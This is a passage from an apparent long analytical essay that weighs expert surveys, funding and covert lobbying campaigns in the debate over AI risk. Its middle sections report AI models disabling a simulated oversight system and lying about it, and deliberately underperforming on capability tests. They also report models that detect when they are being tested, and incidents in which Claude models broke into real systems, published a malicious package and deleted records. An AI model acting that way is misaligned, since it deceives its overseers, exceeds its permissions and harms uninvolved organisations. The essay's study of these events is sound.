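Funding for AI safety is unusually well documented for a covert campaign. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the movement's guide to its own organisations, has "Funding" as one of its sixteen categories. In spring 2026 a researcher set out to find the staff and spending of every group in the field and could work almost entirely from public information (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, 2026). *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes the same donors in an academic handbook. By contrast, Theodore Sterling's tobacco funding was revealed only in court. Still, safety groups now sponsor online creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a public list of grants is of little use to viewers who never see it.

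Many people who warn of catastrophe have no share in an AI company and no grant from these donors. Some gave something up to speak, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such a machine would be hard to control, and the book was published in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was.

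These dates show that neither the donors nor the companies invented the idea, but they leave open why so many more people talk about it now than in 2014, which is what both groups of critics want to explain. People can also mislead the public by amplifying a warning because it is profitable rather than because it is true. Adelstein is right to reply to Sacks that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it", but their belief also gives us no reason to think the risk is real.

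### What evidence would settle it?

Sacks would need to show both that the money changed opinion, which his poll does not do, and that the donors paid for particular conclusions. The equivalent of the tobacco lawyers who vetted grants would be an Open Philanthropy officer who rejected or suppressed a good study because it found AI less dangerous than expected. Former staff and rejected applicants could describe such a case if one occurred, but neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt presents one in the argument Roytburg reports.

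Moskovitz would also need a motive. Cigarette companies profited from doubt, but it isn't obvious how he profits from fear of AI. The best answer is that he and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which in November 2026 was preparing a share listing that Business Standard put at a record $81.3 billion. That is a conflict of interest, and readers of research from groups funded by either man should know about it. But some organisations in the movement campaign for a pause in building advanced AI, which seems unlikely to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

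Critics of the AI companies need evidence of what executives believe. Microsoft's opponents had internal memos in which Bill Gates and others admitted that DR-DOS was the better product. A memo in which an AI executive called extinction a useful fiction would be just as damaging, but nobody has published one. Without such a memo, critics could still show that the warnings had the effect they describe if they found a rule on discrimination or deepfakes that lawmakers dropped because a company had persuaded them to worry about extinction instead. Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act suggests such a case, but he would need lobbying records or testimony from the negotiators to prove it.

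Both versions also depend on what experts believe. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objects that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years and whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. She calls this false balance, the same objection biologists made to "teach the controversy". The biologists could point to overwhelming agreement in their field. Weiss-Blatt's objection is fair only if AI researchers agree to a similar extent that the danger is not real.

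### Can both versions be true?

Taken literally, the two accounts contradict each other about who benefits, since the alarm threatens the American AI industry in one and is the industry's most successful strategy in the other. Sacks relies on both, blaming outside donors for turning the public against AI and Anthropic for frightening the public to its own advantage. Weiss-Blatt has also combined them. In an earlier Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she argued that Altman presented his company as frightening because the fear helped OpenAI. Salon (2024) observed that some of the people who warn loudest of extinction are also among the industry's biggest champions.

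More modest versions of this view are compatible with each other. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans closed the legal shops. In the same way, donors could pay for warnings they believe while a company repeats the warnings because they make its product sound powerful. This could happen without coordination, whether the danger is large or small.

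Some of the people who fear AI most accept part of this view. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's share listing, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while it lobbies for "self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed it. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence could end humanity, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

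The Center for AI Safety also signed, and its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. The center has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose founder was an early investor in Anthropic. If donors, safety groups and Anthropic were working together to frighten the public, it would be odd for the center to publish this just before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Its decision is easier to explain if it thinks that the danger is real and that Anthropic is making money from it.

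## How far experts agree about AI risk

By Ceccarelli's definition, a dispute about AI risk is a manufactured controversy only if the relevant experts overwhelmingly agree. People on both sides say there is such agreement, but they differ on what the experts believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, cites a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. (Misaligned AI tends to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it.) On the other side, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". Both rely on surveys of thousands of AI researchers.

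"AI risk" covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly. Some harms have already happened, and researchers have recorded dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour in tests. Loss of human control and human extinction are predictions. Many experts accept the recorded facts but reject both predictions.

### Harms that have already happened

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and several of his critics took part, including Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton was also a senior adviser. The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, but their participation makes it harder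 to dismiss as the work of one camp.

Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Criminals and groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. AI's mistakes have also led to wrong diagnoses, financial losses and legal briefs that cite nonexistent cases.

They are much less sure how common these harms are, because few people have collected systematic data. In one study they cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients came to harm. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Research in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, while several other studies found fewer jobs for people starting out in the most exposed occupations.

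Citing the dispute over job losses to suggest that AI has not yet harmed anyone would repeat what intelligent design advocates did with Orr and Coyne's paper.

### Misbehaviour in tests

Researchers have also found AI models deceiving people. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, which makes such tests harder to interpret.

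A sceptic could fairly reply that the researchers set up these situations, and that a model told to succeed at all costs was more or less doing as it was told. Bengio and colleagues concede that models did not consistently behave this way in ordinary use, and that when they did in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But the report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and the evidence became much stronger in 2026.

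On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In these tests, a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error in a partner company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

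Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. The case that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model needed an email address to register, and the email provider required a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

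Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, partly because of an experiment in which its researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish its task.

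In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went on to delete records. In a third case, an unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

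LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that careless people built a leaky sandbox, also applies here. Anthropic accepts that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But poor isolation doesn't explain why a model that knew its target was real attacked it without checking whether it was allowed to. It also doesn't explain a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

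Anthropic investigated itself and uses the incidents to argue for slower AI development, so people who suspect it of advertising its products through fear may question its account. But it notified the organisations affected, published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also corrected its own milder account from July, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to look powerful.

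Recorded incidents now show that AI systems sometimes take harmful actions nobody wanted. They do not show that AI is plotting against people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they did. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs and two newer models in about 30%. This result can support optimism, because the rate fell, or pessimism, because 30% is still a lot.

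### Could people lose control of AI?

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, they write, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some think such a catastrophe is implausible because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch the problem. Others think human extinction is a plausible result.

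In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That reason is already less convincing, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 got around one obstacle after another. However, Mythos 5 was not trying to stay out of human control, and its behavior does not show whether it could have done so against determined opposition.

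Experts have continued to disagree since then. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In October, LeCun was still dismissing such fears.

Experts agree more about what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, includes assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. But the consensus is on a research agenda, and people can agree that a danger should be measured while expecting very different results.

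### The survey behind the 5% figure

The most quoted figure on extinction comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey in full. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. All participants estimated how good or bad the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" would be, assuming someone builds it. The researchers defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each participant also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

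| What participants estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the overall effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
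| Chance that AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when answers are ranked, so it does not show how far apart they are. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. These invented answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as for the question in the second row. A headline that "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" would be accurate for only one of the five. Another sees no chance of extinction, and another thinks it is more likely than not.

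The wording also matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the chance in the third row cannot be higher than the chance in the second. Yet the median answer in the third row was twice the median in the second. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, even though the answers as a whole were. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

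Grace and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording in their questions about timing. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Forecasts that shift by 69 years with the wording are not precise, but they still give a rough picture of what researchers think, which is that the future is very uncertain. About 68% expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

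Some critics think the survey makes AI researchers seem more worried than they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many people like him declined, the results would overstate the field's alarm.

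AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly strong reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so safety campaigners were not responsible for the figure. But it is less impressive as expert judgement because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. Grace and colleagues accept that their participants, though experts in AI, may not be good forecasters.

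The answers about research may be more useful than the probabilities for judging consensus. About 70% of participants wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Quoting only one of these figures can make the field look alarmed or dismissive.

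*An International Agreement* supports its claim of broad consensus partly by citing the 38% of survey respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave less than 10%, and the question did not mention misaligned AI.

### Asking for one worry

In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words and sorted the answers into categories. Only about 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

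Karanam bases the claim that researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat on this result, but the survey doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity might easily name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. The 3% also depends on the categories, since O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Together, the three add up to at most about 8%, which is still a small minority.

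The survey shows that most researchers in 2024 did not put extinction first, and that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Both results are consistent with the 2023 survey, where most participants were optimists who would not rule out disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction hides their uncertainty, while AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey is the weaker of the two because only 4% of those invited responded. Both criticisms have some merit.

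### Newer surveys and panels

Two large expert panels have since assessed the risk of catastrophes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which panel members answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. In late 2025 the panel judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

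That definition covers very different events. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so AI could cause a $100 billion "catastrophe" without killing anyone.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a much higher threshold. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. This suggests that much of the disagreement about danger comes from disagreement about the speed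 of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor have also debated with their critics.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 70%, and the general public gave only 35%.

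Opinion about AI development may also have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of the participants in the AI Impacts survey had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the gap between the figures does not measure the change exactly. Support for a pause also does not show how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone can want a pause because they think extinction is likely or because they think it is unlikely but too terrible to risk.

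### Who counts as an expert?

Each of these results depends on who was invited to take part. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and engineers who only use it. The 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) included people with a year of professional experience in machine learning or graduate courses in it.

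A 2026 event at Harvard shows how much survey answers can depend on who is asked. The organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as in the second row of the table above. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. AI had improved since the researchers were surveyed and the wording had changed slightly, but people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

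The choice of whom to ask can also lower the figure. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. It isn't obvious which group to trust. The experts know more about AI, and the superforecasters have a better record of prediction, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Biologists didn't face this problem in the dispute over ID, because the people who study the history of life are plainly the experts on whether evolution happened.

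### What the public statements show

Signatures are weaker evidence than surveys, as the *Dissent from Darwinism* petition showed. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed it, but a person could sign it whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%.

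The statement does refute the idea that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, because Hinton and Bengio signed it. Scientists also signed the *Dissent*, but surveys find almost no support for ID among biologists, whereas they find worry about extinction among AI researchers well beyond those who signed the statement.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Prince Harry's and Bannon's signatures are evidence of wide political appeal, but not of expert opinion. The statement also uses consensus in an unusual way, because it makes scientific agreement about safety a condition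 for building superintelligence, without claiming that scientists already agree it would be dangerous.

### How this compares with evolution

In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 98% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted that humans have evolved over time. Surveys of AI researchers show nothing close to that level of agreement about extinction or loss of control. More importantly, the agreement on evolution rests on more than a century of evidence from fossils, anatomy and genetics that scientists tested independently. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest mostly on argument, because nobody can test them by experiment.

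For this reason, a campaign that tells legislators that experts disagree about extinction is telling the truth, whatever its motives, and on that point it is not comparable to "teach the controversy". Weiss-Blatt's complaint of false balance also fails, because AI researchers do not agree that the danger is unreal. The comparison is much closer when a campaign denies that AI has done any harm, or that AI systems have misbehaved in ways their makers did not intend. No survey has measured expert agreement that these things have happened, as Pew did for evolution, but the evidence that they have is public and specific. To judge any campaign fairly, we therefore have to start by identifying which of the following claims it denies.

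| Claim | Standing | What it means to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| People have used AI for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, and its errors have done harm | Settled | Contradicts documented cases |
| How common and how costly these harms are | Unknown | Any confident figure, high or low, goes beyond the data |
| AI models have deceived testers and broken into real systems without permission | Settled | Contradicts published experiments and Anthropic's own admissions |
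| Such behaviour will become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable | Contested | Takes one side of a real disagreement |
| People could permanently lose control of AI | Contested | Takes one side of a real disagreement |
| AI could cause human extinction | Contested | Departs from most researchers surveyed in 2023, who gave it at least a 5% chance, but contradicts no tested result |
| The probability of extinction | Unknown | Rejecting a particular number is reasonable, but does not show that the risk is zero |

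## What the funded campaigns say, and who appears to be saying it

Much of the political advertising that AI money paid for in 2026 doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't dispute the dangers of AI either. One online ad told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress, had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another told voters in Texas that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". The same super PAC, Leading the Future, funded both ads. Koltai (2026) describes them in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a study for the investigative news organisation Bellingcat that covers more than 300 online video campaigns.

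### Leading the Future and its rival

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and opposes AI regulation that it thinks would hold back innovation. Federal election filings show that it has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Shortly before the November elections, it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that courts Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, a super PAC that courts Republicans.

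Its main opponent is Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Public First Action also funds a super PAC for each party, and their ads likewise seem to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, one backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the other backed the Democrat Colin Allred, in ads that did not mention AI. Transformer reported that Allred and another candidate the network supported had hardly any public record on AI. The network said that both had expressed "strong views" in private, which voters cannot check.

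Spending AI money on ads about other subjects is a method that *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The method is to raise a very large fund, then use it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and reward possible allies in both parties. The ads only have to help or hurt a candidate, so they can be about whatever moves voters in that district, and politicians will know who paid and why even if voters don't.

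Sledge, writing for The Intercept, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in New York City. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but super PACs also have a simpler reason to spend money in safe seats. Although the money can't change who wins, the winner may be grateful, and the super PAC can claim a victory.

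A persistent voter could find out who paid for Leading the Future's ads, because super PACs have to report their donors. The names Think Big and American Mission don't identify the funders, but the filings connect both groups to Leading the Future, and Leading the Future to Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action's money is harder to trace. It has given its three super PACs $24.3 million but, as a non-profit of its kind, does not have to name its own donors. Anthropic has announced its gifts to Public First Action, but Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not be used on elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition for all of the money, other donors paid for the election ads.

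### Build American AI and the $5,000 videos

Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can also keep its donors private. In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future complained of a "patchwork of regulation", which is an argument about which government should make the rules. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could accept that argument.

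In 2026 Build American AI began paying influencers. One of the agencies involved offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in influencers and politics, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May. According to a passage quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, agencies offered influencers, for example, $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's technological rise. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said it aimed to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans.

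The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) adds that the vendors cultivated "left-of-center" influencers and that the resulting ads on TikTok and Instagram were undisclosed. It is a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, but its account rests on Lorenz's reporting, which is strong evidence because Lorenz had the offer itself and an explanation from someone working on the campaign. The $5,000 is the price of one video, so we can't infer the cost of the whole campaign from it.

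The message about China changes the question from what American companies should have to do about safety to whether America will stay ahead. It is compatible with AI being dangerous, and it even depends on AI being powerful, since a useless technology would be no threat in Chinese hands.

Build American AI's funding is less clear. In May its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or any of its affiliates. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

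Leamer had no obvious reason to invent a funder. But he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, who gave money to Leading the Future, which in turn funds Leamer's group. In that case the denials would be accurate but would omit this important link. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up Leading the Future, and OpenAI says he has no involvement now. The company describes the Brockmans' donations as personal. Obsolete quotes Teddy Schleifer of the *New York Times* as saying that a personal donation lets a company disown the money or take credit for it, as convenient. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

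Both groups changed their positions during 2026. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a fairly strict AI bill in Illinois, Build American AI also endorsed it. Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act after spending millions to oppose its sponsor, Bores. Transformer points out that these changes followed OpenAI's own, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. The shift might be expected if the groups' funders disagree with each other, but it fits badly with a simple strategy of delay.

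### The invented "doomer"

OpenAI's employees were uneasy about all this, and at a tense meeting in May some of them pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June the company published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. The statement also said that groups working on AI policy should not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several sockpuppet accounts on X. (A sockpuppet account hides who runs it behind an invented identity.)

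Lorenz had exposed the accounts with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. Two of the accounts pretended to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" attacked people who warn about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. In the passages that Obsolete reproduces, John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away, called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

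Some of the posts were nastier. One answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Various people associated with the super PAC later blamed inflammatory talk about AI for attacks on Altman, although a contractor for their own side had been publishing some of it.

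This is the best-supported case of concealment in the industry's campaigns, because the sponsor admitted the connection. The admission does not show that anyone at Build American AI ordered the posts or read them, and the dryer lint suggests that whoever wrote them was partly joking. Obsolete also doesn't suggest that the attacker had seen the account. But a reader who missed the joke would have concluded that people worried about AI are violent cranks.

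Intelligent design's advocates never went quite as far as inventing a person. In Ohio, Meyer and Wells gave a misleading impression of what biologists thought, but the biologists were real, so the National Center for Science Education could ask them, which nobody could do with John Doomer.

### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" requesting comment for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The email already included the article's full title, along with loaded questions and an offer of a written interview only. Calvin passed it to Johnston, who reported his findings in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

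Acutus, which called itself "independent reporting", had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any editors or reporters. An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as written entirely by AI and another 28% as written partly by AI. AI detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also had the site's code, which any visitor's browser downloads. The code contained a form with a box for background information "for the AI to use when generating questions and writing the story" and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" might ask. Chen was almost certainly a program. According to the site's records, an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and someone had published them anyway, typically ten seconds after dealing with the last correction.

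Only about 15% of the articles, roughly fourteen, were about AI. They criticised Anthropic, objected to AI laws in both Democratic and Republican states, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. One was about John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns for AI safety and had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. The article listed the clients of Sherman's video production firm and said Acutus had asked each of them whether it would keep working with him. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Chen had also written to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

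Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is a chain, and some of its links are much stronger than others:

1. From Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire. Johnston inferred this link. He found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. The articles also favoured several of the firm's clients, and one quoted Hynes as an expert.
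2. From Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Novus listed it publicly as a client.
3. From Targeted Victory to Leading the Future. The consulting firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC.
4. From Leading the Future to OpenAI. Brockman's donations are on record, but OpenAI denies that the company funds or directs the group.

Even if all these connections are real, a public relations firm does many things that a particular client didn't ask for. Most of the site's articles were unrelated to AI, and many promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency or Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston's headline said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. In the article, he wrote more cautiously that "if I'm right" the super PAC "may be using Acutus" to push its agenda.

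Leading the Future then confirmed part of this. The super PAC said that a third-party vendor seemed to have used the platform, that it had known nothing about the platform before the article appeared, and that it had dismissed the vendor. So a contractor probably did use Acutus. There is no public evidence that OpenAI paid for the site or knew of it. Landymore, of the news site Futurism, fairly called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", whereas PauseAI described OpenAI as the likely backer. Johnston is not neutral either, since he says an anonymous account tied to the same political operation had been attacking him.

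Hardly anyone read Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls it "a dismal failure" and found in August that it had published nothing since its exposure. But the site may also have been meant for AI systems. Johnston found files that invited AI companies' software to collect the articles, along with a description of the site as "independent journalism". A chatbot that relied on this material could have repeated the site's claims to users who had never heard of it.

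### Influencers paid by the click

A larger operation came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined posts on X whose links passed through the same little-known web address before reaching the promoted article. The address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, and many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. Model Republic is the Midas Project's publication, so this evidence also comes from a critic of the industry, though anyone can check where a link leads. More than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles about AI, and most of their posts did not disclose any payment. Urban Legend declined to comment.

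Model Republic found at least two dozen separate campaigns about AI and sorted them by theme. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and disloyal to the Trump administration, and that the administration was right about China and AI chips, including the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the rest opposed regulation or otherwise defended the industry. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

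Several of the campaigns attacked OpenAI, so they can't all be attributed to "the AI industry". One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, so that group may have paid for those posts, but someone else could have.

Innovation Council Action could be the biggest spender. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in spring 2026 that the group had David Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. That would be almost twice what Leading the Future had spent by the autumn. But the figure is an announced plan, and Transformer describes the group's aims only as "pro-innovation".

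### Covert campaigns about chips and data centres

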